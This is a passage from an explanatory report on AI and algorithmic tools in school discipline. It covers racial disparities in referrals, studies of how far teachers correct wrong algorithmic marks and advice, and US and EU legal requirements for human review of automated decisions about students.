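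Teachers who referred students most frequently effectively doubled the racial gap in referrals. Liu and colleagues found that these gaps came mainly from referrals for interpersonal offences and defiance, and that they partly carried over into suspensions. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Five Percent of School Teachers Account for More Than a Third* reports that frequent referrers were more likely to be white, new to teaching and working in middle schools, and that teachers became much less likely to be frequent referrers after about three years in the job.

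This shows how much a student's record depends on which teachers he has. If Owen had sworn in a different classroom, he might have got a quiet word and no entry. The evidence doesn't prove that these teachers punish the same behaviour unequally. New teachers may get the hardest classes. A teacher who refers everyone ten times as often as her colleagues also makes the absolute gap ten times as wide, even if her ratio of Black to white referrals is the same as theirs.

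### Tired reviewers and vague offences

New teachers probably write more referrals because managing a class is hard and a referral quickly removes a disruptive student from the room. Tiredness could have a similar effect. A teacher may refer Owen on Thursday afternoon for swearing they would have let pass on Monday morning.

Time pressure affects the administrator too. If she has nine referrals to close before the buses leave, she can read each one in a minute, but finding the student who saw the hearing aid might take twenty minutes. She is likely to skip that search, even though it is the part of her work that most needs a person, while software could have read the referrals.

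Mistakes are more likely, and harder to discover, when an offence is subjective. Video can correct a mistaken first impression of a fight, but it may not settle whether a student was defiant. With so little evidence, an adult relies on what she expects of the student, which gives stereotypes more influence. Duchesneau (2024), in *Sounding the Alarm on Black Girls and School Discipline*, cites a federal report which found that Black girls were more likely than white girls to face discipline for things like dress, talking back and defiance. Eighteen per cent of Black girls received disciplinary referrals, compared with 9 per cent of white girls.

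Such cases are a large part of school discipline. Losen found that most districts suspend students for what he calls minor offences, such as repeated lateness and dress code violations, rather than for unsafe behaviour.

### When the reviewer and the software make the same mistakes

Some software learns from educators' decisions like these. Risk scores may use past discipline records, and language models learn from text that people wrote. If a company trained a program on the California district's referrals, about a third of the training examples would come from 5 per cent of the teachers.

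If a program recommends suspending a student whom a teacher called defiant, and the assistant principal agrees, the two judgements may not be independent. The program may have learned to recommend harsh penalties for defiance from the assistant principal's own past decisions, or from those of people who think as she does.

If the software and the reviewer are each right about whether to suspend a student in 80 cases out of 100, the value of their agreement depends on whether they make mistakes in the same cases.

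| | Mistakes unrelated | Half of mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| They disagree | 32 | 20 | 0 |
| Share of agreed decisions that are right | 94% | 88% | 80% |

The more mistakes the software and the reviewer share, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a recommendation is right. A school that judged its software by how often administrators agreed with it would give its highest rating to the case in the last column, where the reviewer catches none of the software's mistakes. The table applies only to a reviewer who makes up her own mind. If she defers to the software, the school can learn even less from her agreement.

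An educator's opinion is a better check when it rests on information the software never had. The assistant principal who questioned Maya may have the same prejudices as everyone else in the building, but she didn't learn about the hearing aid from old discipline records. If she had only reread the supervisor's report, she would have relied on the same two facts as the software, quite possibly with the same biases.

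Disagreement isn't proof of good judgement either. An administrator may reject a fair recommendation because she likes the student's parents.

### What consistent rules could fix

Schools might do better to rely less on educators' judgement if it is this uneven. A rule that counts offences would give Greg and Darnell the same consequence for the same second offence, unlike the teachers in the experiments. Lee and colleagues recommend clearer guidelines so that administrators apply the options consistently. If everyone in a fight started from the same consequence, the 2.5-point gap would probably shrink.

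The rule might treat Darnell and Greg equally by being harsher to Greg. The teachers were no more troubled by Greg's second incident than by his first, but many discipline matrices increase the consequence for any second offence. A school that wants to treat Darnell as leniently as the teachers treated Greg has to write that leniency into the rule.

A fair rule also has to count things that different adults would record in the same way, so it suits lateness better than disrespect. In the southern district, a rule about consequences would have corrected little in cases of disruption, because administrators already treated the referred students similarly, and it would have left the gap in referrals unchanged.

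Someone also has to check how the rule affects different groups, because a rule that never mentions race or disability can still disadvantage some students more than others. Lai (2018) cites two decades of research documenting the disparate effects of zero-tolerance policies on students of colour, low-income students and students with disabilities. People applied those policies, sometimes unevenly, so software might do somewhat better with the same rules.

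Finally, the rule needs exceptions, or the school will suspend Maya. Exceptions make biased decisions possible again, but a school can reduce this risk by requiring administrators to ask every student in a fight what happened just before it.

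## How often educators correct wrong software output

Suppose software recommends a two-day suspension for a student who swore, but the district's discipline matrix allows at most a detention. The assistant principal has a copy of the matrix. A school that relies on her as a safeguard assumes she will notice the conflict and change the recommendation to a detention, rather than just shorten the suspension to one day.

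A search found no experiments in which educators reviewed disciplinary recommendations, though some may exist. Researchers have tested educators on other kinds of wrong advice, mostly about marks and feedback. In those studies, educators often left part of an error in place, even when they could easily have checked it.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) measured how far 1,339 teachers in Greece corrected a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with five answers, a checklist of which were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the others read that an algorithmic grading system had. They then entered the mark they thought the student deserved.

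The score of 5 was wrong in both versions. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version, with four correct answers, and a 2 in the lenient version, with one. A computer randomly assigned each teacher one version and one label. The score was very easy to check because each correct answer was worth two points, so no combination of right and wrong answers could add up to 5.

The researchers scored each teacher on what they call the grading fairness gap:

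gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

If the software gives a 5 when the fair mark is 8 and a teacher leaves it alone, the gap between her mark and the fair one is 3. If she raises it to 6.5, the gap is 1.5, and she has corrected half of the error. If she overshoots and gives a 9, the gap is 1.

| Error in the suggested mark | Label | Average gap | Share of the error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
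| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | Algorithm | 1.58 | 47% |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | Algorithm | 1.81 | 40% |

The last column is approximate because it treats every gap as uncorrected error, and some teachers overshot.

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the algorithm label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the gap under the colleague label. The unadjusted increase is 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. There is good evidence that the label mattered, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the real increase could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 36 per cent.

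The 22 per cent is the average size of the remaining error, not the share of errors that teachers missed. An average gap of 1.58 could mean that about half the teachers left the 5 unchanged while the rest corrected it fully, or that every teacher corrected it about halfway. A school would want to know which, because it could replace a few careless reviewers but not every reviewer.

For lenient marks, the researchers detected no difference between the labels. That result is too imprecise on its own to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when they analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

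Teachers also corrected harsh errors more fully than lenient ones, regardless of the supposed source. *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article about the research, correctly reports that teachers corrected lenient errors at similar rates whatever the source. In both cases, however, they corrected less than half of the error. Perhaps they disliked taking marks away from a student. If so, the finding is mildly encouraging for discipline, where the reviewer's job is often to make a recommendation less severe.

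The study was preregistered: the researchers recorded their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The public part of that plan covers less than the finished study. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to compare two groups of 300 teachers, one for each label, and to measure how close their marks came to the original grader's. The public part doesn't mention harsh and lenient errors. The researchers may have planned that comparison in the hidden part of the record, but an outsider can't confirm it.

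### How much of the error came from anchoring

Teachers left nearly half of the error uncorrected even when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague. Goulas and colleagues see strong anchoring to the 5 under both labels. This is plausible, but the experiment can't measure it, because every teacher saw a 5. Some might have given a 7 without seeing a suggested mark, perhaps because they thought the one wrong answer was the most important.

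In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers register a trial that could settle the question. They plan to give some teachers no AI input, some a suggested mark, and some the same mark with an explanation.

The missing comparison matters to a school deciding whether to buy software. The 0.30 points is how much worse the outcome is when a harsh suggestion comes from an algorithm instead of a colleague. But if an assistant principal now reads referrals with no suggested punishment, the software would introduce one. If anchoring is strong, adding a suggestion could do more harm than labelling it as an algorithm's.

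### Distrust of the algorithm

The Greek teachers were fairly sceptical of AI grading, and many principals would expect sceptical staff to be good at catching software's mistakes. On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on whether they would be willing to let it grade, and −1.33 on whether letting it grade is ethically acceptable. Forty-eight per cent used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons.

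Their written comments raised concerns that also apply to school discipline. One respondent asked whether AI can perceive "special circumstances, such as a student's absence due to illness". Others mentioned learning difficulties and abused children. About three-quarters of the comments that expressed reservations were about morally relevant circumstances that AI might miss, rather than technical limits.

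Yet these teachers, as a group, corrected a harsh mark less when it came from the algorithm than when it came from a colleague. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The teachers answered the general questions about AI after the marking task, which may have influenced their answers. Still, a principal can't assume that staff who complain about the software are checking it.

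In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of AI in classrooms, teachers said they wouldn't fully trust AI's decisions. Many worried that their students would, though the students said they trusted human teachers more. One teacher with 15 years' experience thought students might trust the software more because they might suspect a teacher of forming groups just to separate troublemakers. If that teacher is right, Owen may be less likely to object to a punishment that a computer recommended, and the assistant principal would lose the person most likely to tell her it was wrong.

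### Why a harsh mark might look competent

Goulas and colleagues tried to explain the deference with a mediation analysis, a method for finding steps between a cause and its effect. After marking the exercise, teachers rated the source of the 5 on ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility. They also rated how well they understood the reasoning behind the mark. For each rating, the researchers multiplied the effect of the algorithm label on the rating by the change in the gap for each extra point of that rating.

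For ability, the product in the harsh version was 0.218 points, or 73 per cent of the label's estimated effect of 0.300. For responsibility it was 0.143, almost half. The ratings overlap, so these shares add up to more than 100 per cent and can't be read as separate parts of the effect. The researchers conclude that teachers let the harsh mark stand because strictness made the algorithm seem competent and accountable.

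The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The teachers rated the source after entering a mark, so a teacher who had left the 5 in place may have rated its source generously to justify her decision. The researchers therefore call the analysis suggestive.

The paper also contradicts itself. It reports that teachers rated the colleague as more capable than the algorithm in both versions, but then attributes the harsh result to the algorithm's higher perceived ability. If the label lowered the ability rating, the product of the two effects can be positive only if teachers who rated the grader lower left more of the error uncorrected, which would be nearly the opposite of the proposed explanation. Districts shouldn't base training on the idea that reviewers defer to software because they admire it.

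### Which teachers deferred more

The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest in four groups:

| Group | Increase in the gap with the algorithm label |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.53 points |
| Teachers who reported high technological literacy | 0.49 points |
| Teachers younger than 51 | 0.46 points |
| Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate | 0.44 points |

The effect was small, and may have been zero, among older teachers, science teachers, teachers less confident with technology, and those with only a bachelor's degree. Monash Business School says younger, better qualified and more confident teachers are the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

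The evidence doesn't establish that some groups of teachers defer to the algorithm more than others. An effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another without the groups differing, and for some comparisons, including age, the confidence intervals overlap. Goulas and colleagues advise caution for this reason. The figures also compare how each group treated the algorithm with how the same group treated a colleague. A young teacher could therefore have deferred more to the algorithm than to a colleague and still have been more accurate than an older teacher, whether the recommendation was labelled as the algorithm's or a colleague's.

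Years of teaching made no significant difference to the effect. Respondents averaged about 20 years' experience, so the study provides no evidence that experienced teachers are unaffected.

### From a mark to a punishment

Some features of the experiment carry over to discipline fairly well. Harsh errors are the ones a student most needs a reviewer to catch. An assistant principal who compares a recommended suspension with the matrix is in much the same position as the Greek teachers, because she also has the correct answer in front of her. If the software recommended four days for a student who deserved one, and she corrected 47 per cent of the error, the student would be suspended for about two and a half days.

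That figure is not a sound basis for policy, because each teacher in the experiment marked one exercise, in a survey that typically took seven minutes, and nothing they entered affected a real student. The assistant principal has to tell Owen he is suspended, and may have to explain it to his parents. Her job involves accountability to other people, complex tasks and time pressure. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which accountability reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure increased it.

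Disciplinary decisions also rarely have one clearly correct answer. Goulas and colleagues say that when the right response is unclear, people may rely more on the algorithm or more on their own judgement. Humanities teachers deferred more to the algorithm, which suggests the first possibility, since their marking is often more subjective. A school might therefore worry most about recommendations for subjective offences such as defiance and disrespect, although the evidence for this is thin.

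The biggest difference is that the Greek teachers had every fact they needed, while an assistant principal reading the report on Maya's shove would not learn about the hearing aid. The experiment tested whether reviewers fix an error they can see, which is easier than finding one that requires outside information. If teachers leave about half of a visible error in place, there is little reason to expect better results when the reviewer must leave her office to discover the error. Talking with the student could make up for this, because the student may tell her what the report omits. The Greek teachers had no student to talk to.

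### Tutors who rejected good advice

Reviewers can also reject correct recommendations. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied both this mistake and the acceptance of wrong recommendations. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example whether it was specific and credited effort rather than talent. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers.

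Everyone judged 20 examples without AI and 20 in each of four AI-assisted formats. The AI judged 16 of every 20 correctly. Three of its four mistakes were harsh, meaning it rejected good praise. The table compares three of the five formats.

| How often people were right | No AI | AI's verdict | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, where the AI was wrong | 48% | 34% | 25% |
| Others, where the AI was wrong | 46% | 25% | 20% |
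| Tutors, where the AI was right | 75% | 79% | 84% |
| Others, where the AI was right | 78% | 87% | 89% |
| Tutors, overall | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Others, overall | 71% | 74% | 75% |

The top two rows are the closest this research comes to a rate of correction. When the AI's verdict was wrong, tutors gave the right answer about a third of the time and the other participants about a quarter. Both groups had got nearly half of similar examples right without the AI, so the wrong verdicts evidently led some people to miss examples they would otherwise have got right.

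The column without AI also shows that people and the AI found the same examples hard. People working alone correctly answered about three-quarters of the examples the AI got right, but only about half of those it got wrong. They had not seen the AI's answers, so deference cannot explain these shared mistakes.

Written reasons made people more likely to accept the verdict, whether or not it was right. People also took longer, about ten to twelve seconds per example instead of six or seven, without becoming significantly more accurate. A vendor that adds an explanation to each recommendation may therefore make reviewers slower and more trusting without improving their accuracy.

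Across all the formats, people with AI advice were on average significantly more accurate than people without it, but the gain was small and they were still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80 per cent of the time. If tutors kept accepting and rejecting the AI's verdicts at the rates observed when it gave a plain verdict, the advice would help them only if the AI were right more than about three-quarters of the time. With an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time, they would be right about 61 per cent of the time with its advice and 64 per cent without it. In practice, tutors might notice that the AI was often wrong and trust it less.

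The tutors were more sceptical of the AI than the others, so they caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. Because most of the advice was good, they were slightly less accurate overall. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but in discipline, accepting a wrongful suspension may do much more harm than softening a deserved one. A school might therefore reasonably prefer sceptical educators, though a student hurt by the one being disciplined might not.

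Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts, but their average age was 22, and without AI they did no better than the people recruited online, who were 39 on average. Age or motivation could explain the gap between the groups as easily as expertise could. Because the AI did better alone, the researchers also ask whether such decisions need human intervention at all. That's a fair question for judging a sentence of praise, but an assistant principal can go and find out something the AI didn't know, which nobody in the study could do.

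### Advice that matches a stereotype

Other experiments found less deference to algorithms. In a study of public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. Those shown the algorithm's prediction followed it no more than those shown the expert's, and a second experiment produced the same result.

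In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers didn't find the pattern when they later repeated the design with civil servants, so the evidence for it is mixed.

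If some school administrators behave this way, their review could make the outcomes of fair software unfair. Suppose a program wrongly recommends suspending 10 Black and 10 white students out of equal numbers of each. It treats the two groups alike, so it could pass a paired test. A reviewer corrects 6 of the mistakes about white students but only 4 of those about Black students, because a harsh recommendation for a Black student seems more believable to her. Four white students and six Black students are then wrongly suspended, a disparity that would show up only across many cases.

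Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies of automation bias, write that people may rely too much on a system that confirms what they already believe and too little on one that would correct them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, have registered a trial to test whether AI support changes disparities in teachers' grading that are linked to students' names.

### What teachers change in practice

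Researchers can measure correction directly in experiments by planting errors. Records from ordinary use don't allow this, but they show how often teachers change the software's output. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,349 AI-drafted comments on students' short answers. The 117 teachers who reviewed the comments sent 1,050 of them (78 per cent) unchanged.

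Fifty-seven of the teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds of theirs or more. Some of the 57 may have seen only a few drafts, since teachers averaged fewer than 12 each and the number varied widely. Even so, "teachers review the output" can be said of a group in which half have never changed a draft.

Borchers and colleagues didn't establish which drafts were wrong, so the 78 per cent figure is not the share of errors that teachers failed to correct. Teachers also marked each student's answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote a comment based on that label. A teacher who accepted the draft had therefore already judged the answer herself, unlike an administrator who accepts a recommended suspension before forming a view.

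An edit also does not mean that the teacher found a mistake. Teachers shortened the drafts they edited from 48 words to 41 on average, often cutting an explanation down to a brief correction. If a district counted edits to behaviour plans as proof of human oversight, many of those edits would only be cuts for length.

Teachers' own accounts of reviewing AI output sound more reassuring, but a school can't use them to tell a careful reviewer from one who only clicks "accept". In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an engineering teacher compares AI grading to a new teaching assistant and adds, "I still review and make final grading decisions." That may be true of this teacher, but the 57 who never edited a draft could have said much the same.

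### When correction is more likely

Educators are probably less likely to correct a wrong recommendation when it takes more effort to check. According to Romeo and Conti, earlier research found that people are more likely to trust an automated system too much when its output is harder to verify. An assistant principal can check a detention for lateness by opening the attendance record, but to check a suspension for defiance, she has to find people who were in the room and ask them what happened.

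Mental overload also makes people less able to check software output, so an administrator with nine referrals to close before the buses leave may miss a wrong recommendation. Accountability should help, as long as she has to justify accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting one.

As disciplinary software becomes more accurate, teachers can become less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. If 2 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, a teacher will see about one wrong recommendation in every 50, and after so many correct ones she may have stopped checking. The school may still be better off because there are fewer mistakes to catch, but it can't assume that teachers will catch the same share of them as before.

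In these studies, seniority, dislike of AI and written explanations from the software did not reliably make reviewers better at correcting wrong output. Training might help, and Megalokonomou's team is developing a programme for teachers.

Nobody seems to have measured how often an administrator, with or without software, would find out about something like Maya's hearing aid.

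## What the law requires of the person who decides

An American public school has to let Maya tell her side before it sends her home, regardless of what an administrator might find out about the hearing aid on her own. That rule dates from 1975, long before this software existed, and it is more specific than most new AI laws about what the decision-maker has to do.

### Goss v. Lopez and the student's side

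*Goss v. Lopez* began with nine students in Columbus, Ohio, whose schools had suspended them for up to ten days during a period of unrest in 1971. One of them, Dwight Lopez, said he had been an innocent bystander when other students damaged property in the lunchroom. He testified that his school had suspended at least 75 others that day. Nobody told him why the principal thought he was involved or asked him whether he was.

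The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was unconstitutional. For a suspension of ten days or less, a public school has to tell the student what he is accused of. If he denies it, the school also has to explain its evidence and let him give his side of the story. This can all happen in a conversation minutes after the incident. The student has no right to a lawyer or to question witnesses, though longer suspensions may require more formal procedures.

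The Court's reasons apply rather well to software. The Court wrote that disciplinarians act in good faith but often rely on "the reports and advice of others", and that the facts are often in dispute. Justice Powell objected in dissent that Ohio's law allowed a suspension of at most eight school days, less than 5 per cent of the school year, and that the ruling would draw judges into routine discipline.

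Suppose Owen's school set its software to suspend students for a day at their eighth late arrival. The software can count Owen's late arrivals, but if the school sends him home on the basis of a printed slip, it has broken the rule because it hasn't heard from him. Texting his mother doesn't change that. The school could comply by treating the software's output as a proposal and having an administrator talk to Owen before deciding whether to suspend him.

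The in-school suspension that Minga's default policy assigns at that point may not require even that. In *Laney v. Farley* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a one-day in-school suspension didn't take away enough schooling for the rule to apply.

Another problem for Owen is that he wouldn't deny being late. On a narrow reading of the judgment, the school owes an explanation and a hearing only to a student who disputes the charge, so an administrator could ask "Were you late?", hear "Yes", and suspend him without learning about the hospital. But the Court also expected a student to get a chance to put his conduct in context, which supports a broader reading. Under either reading, a sensible administrator would ask Owen why he was late.

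An alert raises a different difficulty, since the school has to explain "what the basis of the accusation is". If monitoring software flags Owen's message about burning the school down, the assistant principal can show him the message without knowing how the software found it. But if an AI-writing detector gives his essay a score of 91 per cent and the school suspends him for cheating, she can tell him the score but not what in the essay produced it, so he can only deny the accusation. The students in Lawrence whose photographs the software had deleted were in much the same position, unless they had copies.

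The Supreme Court has not decided whether a score alone counts as an explanation of the evidence, but Goss v. Lopez gives a student good grounds to argue that it doesn't. The Court accepted that holding 75 hearings would have been a burden and that the school may have needed to clear the lunchroom at once, but it still required the principal to gather "facts relating to Lopez specifically" before punishing him. A risk score is weak evidence of such facts because it is based on how students with similar records behaved. The school can avoid this problem by basing its decision on evidence it can explain, such as an earlier draft of a disputed essay.

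If a student's presence poses a continuing danger or threatens to disrupt teaching, the school may remove him first and hear his side as soon as practicable. An alert about a threat could therefore justify sending Owen out of class this morning, but the school would still have to talk with him about it.

The judgment doesn't require the person who decides to be independent of the accuser. One Columbus principal said his school's usual procedure was to hear the student, send for the teacher if their accounts differed, and then believe the teacher. The Court called this "remarkably similar" to what it was now requiring. A principal who always believed the software might claim the same approval. The best reply is in a footnote, where the Court faulted the schools for never giving students a chance to persuade the principals that they were wrong. Students have that chance only if the reviewer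 can change the outcome.

In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that students suspended without a proper hearing could recover only one dollar if the suspension was justified, unless they proved that the lack of a proper hearing had itself harmed them.

### Students with disabilities

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a federal special education law, requires an additional review when a school wants to remove a student with a disability for more than ten school days in a row. Shorter suspensions also require this review if they total more than ten days in a year and form a pattern, for instance because the student's behaviour was similar each time.

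Within ten school days of deciding on such a removal, the district, the parent and relevant members of the team responsible for the student's education plan have to meet. They review the student's file, teachers' observations and anything relevant from the parents. They then answer two questions:

- Did the disability cause the conduct, or have a direct and substantial relationship to it?
- Did the conduct result directly from the school's failure to carry out the student's education plan?

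If either answer is yes, the school generally has to take the student back, study why the behaviour happened, and write or revise a behaviour intervention plan. In cases involving weapons, drugs or serious bodily injury, the school can move the student to another setting for up to 45 school days whatever the answers. Parents who disagree with the outcome can ask for a hearing.

Software cannot hold this meeting, and an AI summary is a poor substitute for the full file because it may omit the teacher's remark that answers the first question. Software could help by counting the days of suspension, and a warning at eight days would be easy to add. If a program suspends a student for two days on six occasions, the total may pass the limit without any administrator having decided on a long removal.

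The review also protects some students whom the school hasn't yet identified as disabled, if it had reason to know they were disabled. For example, a parent may have written to a teacher asking for an evaluation. A system that checks only for a disability label would miss these students.

Maya wouldn't get the review for a one-day suspension, even if she has an education plan because of her hearing. Whoever talks to her has to connect the hearing aid to the shove.

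### Federal rules on race

Until recently, a school could look up how the federal government would view a biased risk score. The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in November 2024 and revised in January 2025, described a school whose software scored students' chances of future serious misconduct. The software had learned from records in which the school had punished Black students more harshly than similar students of other races. Staff relied heavily on the score to set punishments. When parents complained, the principal told them to trust the score because the software had no information about race. The department wrote that it would probably have reason to open an investigation.

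The document now carries a notice that the department has formally rescinded it. It never had the force of law, so its withdrawal didn't legalise any conduct. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin.

The way someone can prove discrimination has changed more. Under a disparate-impact rule, a policy can be unlawful because it falls harder on one group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended that. The Education Department removed this kind of liability from its Title VI regulations in a final rule published on July 24, 2026. Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, report that the regulations date back more than 60 years and that civil rights groups object to the lack of a public comment period. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026),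 in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, write that the rule took effect at once and that state civil rights laws still apply. They expect a legal challenge. The Justice Department had made the same change to its own regulations in December 2025.

The U.S. Department of Education argues that the old rules let demographic data alone establish a violation and pushed schools into racial balancing. Critics reply that intent is much harder to prove, especially when software is involved. A vendor may never have thought about race, and a principal who accepts its recommendations may not know of any disparity. Even a principal who does know isn't necessarily discriminating on purpose, because the Supreme Court has long held that intentional discrimination means acting *because of* a harmful effect on a group, not merely despite it.

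In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals, including families, can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. That left enforcement to the department.

President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025, *Reinstating Commonsense School Discipline Policies*, remains in place. It instructs federal officials, so it doesn't directly tell a principal how to decide a case. The order gave the education secretary 30 days to issue guidance on school discipline and Title VI, according to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025). The main guidance came almost 16 months later, in a letter to schools on August 18, 2026. Education Week reports that the letter tells schools not to take race into account in discipline policies and treats considering data on those policies' racially disparate impact as a violation of federal law.

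Guidance of this kind doesn't bind a court, and Perera's *What the Trump administration's recent guidance on school discipline gets wrong* (2026) disputes its account of civil rights law. A district may still be reluctant to go against it. Mondaq's *Title VI And School Discipline* (2026) reports that the department opened two investigations the same day, one of them into a district that had allegedly told teachers to consider "the disproportionality of discipline on students of color".

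A district that checks its software by comparing how often reviewers override recommendations for Black and white students, and then changes its policy, comes close to doing what the letter condemns. The department that sent the letter published its own figures on suspensions by race thirteen days later. A paired test seems easier to defend, because it uses invented students and looks for different treatment of identical cases, which Title VI forbids under any reading. But the letter is new, and a district should take legal advice before relying on that distinction.

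### State laws on AI in discipline

Oklahoma has the clearest American law on the subject. Under the *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), in force since July 1, 2026, AI tools "shall not be used as the primary basis for student grading, discipline" or other high-stakes decisions. The Act defines "human-in-the-loop" as an educator or authorised employee keeping "oversight, review, and final decision-making authority" over the output. Districts must tell parents every year which AI tools they use and adopt a policy before the 2027–28 school year.

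The Act does not define "primary basis". An assistant principal who cuts a recommended four-day suspension to two and a half days could say in good faith that the decision was hers, even if she would have chosen one day without the software.

The Act's coverage is also odd. It borrows a federal definition of AI that covers systems that build models from data and use them to draw inferences. A program that counts late arrivals probably doesn't qualify. Oklahoma therefore restricts an AI assistant that only suggests a detention, but may not restrict a program that counts late arrivals and assigns a detention before anyone has looked at the case. The duty to keep a human in the loop applies to tools for students and for classroom or educators' work, so a vendor of weapon-detecting cameras could argue that the duty doesn't apply to its product.

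Washington State's Senate passed a stricter bill, SSB 5956, by 35 votes to 13 in February 2026, but the bill died in March. It would have prohibited using an automated system as the "sole or determinative basis" for a suspension, an expulsion or certain other exclusions. The word "determinative" would have mattered because a ban on relying *solely* on software is easy to satisfy. An administrator could read the alert, glance at the student's record, and say that she had relied on both.

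A House committee's version of the Washington State Legislature's *SSB 5956* (2026) would have covered any computational process that materially influences decisions about a student, which would include a counter. It would also have barred schools from suspending anyone based solely on surveillance data without an "independent human investigation". The investigator would have had to review the data, assess its accuracy and reliability, and write down the basis for the decision.

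According to the summary at the end of that version, the investigator also "exercises independent judgment and is not required to defer" to the software, but this phrase is missing from the definition that would have become law. Legislators evidently saw the problem but left the answer for later. The version instead called for several state bodies to report by October 2027 on whether human review was working, including the reviewer's authority to override the software.

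Other states have considered similar wording. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction in 27 states by June 10, of which 11 had become law. Of the enacted laws it describes, only Oklahoma's mentions discipline. Among the bills it listed as proposals, South Carolina's would ban automated high-stakes decisions without "meaningful human oversight", and West Virginia's would stop AI from making such decisions on its own.

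### Europe's rule on automated decisions

In the European Union, the main rule that already applies is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A suspension very probably counts as significant, but a lunch detention may not.

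The rule has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. A state school could hardly rely on a thirteen-year-old's consent to automatic punishment, and the regulation's preamble advises against automated decisions about children. Where a contract or consent does allow an automated decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

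Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a school could try to avoid it by having somebody sign them. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines that the EU's board of regulators has endorsed. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how regulators are likely to judge a school that automatically ticks "Reviewed by Administrator".

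In the *SCHUFA* case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her ability to repay debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would have no protection in practice, since the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

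A school that buys risk scores looks rather like that lender. If a principal nearly always suspends students whom the software rates as high risk, a family could argue that the score was the decision, even though the principal signed the letter. But *SCHUFA* was about a contract with a private lender, and the credit agency was responsible for its own use of the data. A school's software company usually handles data on the school's behalf, which makes the school responsible for both the scoring and the decision. The argument would then be about whether the principal played a meaningful part in the decision. The Court hasn't ruled on a school case of this kind.

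The GDPR also helps a student facing an alert that nobody can explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company can't provide only a formula, or refuse everything as a trade secret. An American student who asks how the detector reached 91 per cent has no equally clear right to an explanation.

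### The EU AI Act and school discipline

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Four uses in education are on the list:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing the level of education that a person should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

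Software that watches students through a webcam during an exam is therefore high-risk, but software that recommends suspending a student for swearing probably isn't. The last item covers student misconduct only during tests, which suggests that the drafters left out the rest of school discipline on purpose, or at least didn't think of it.

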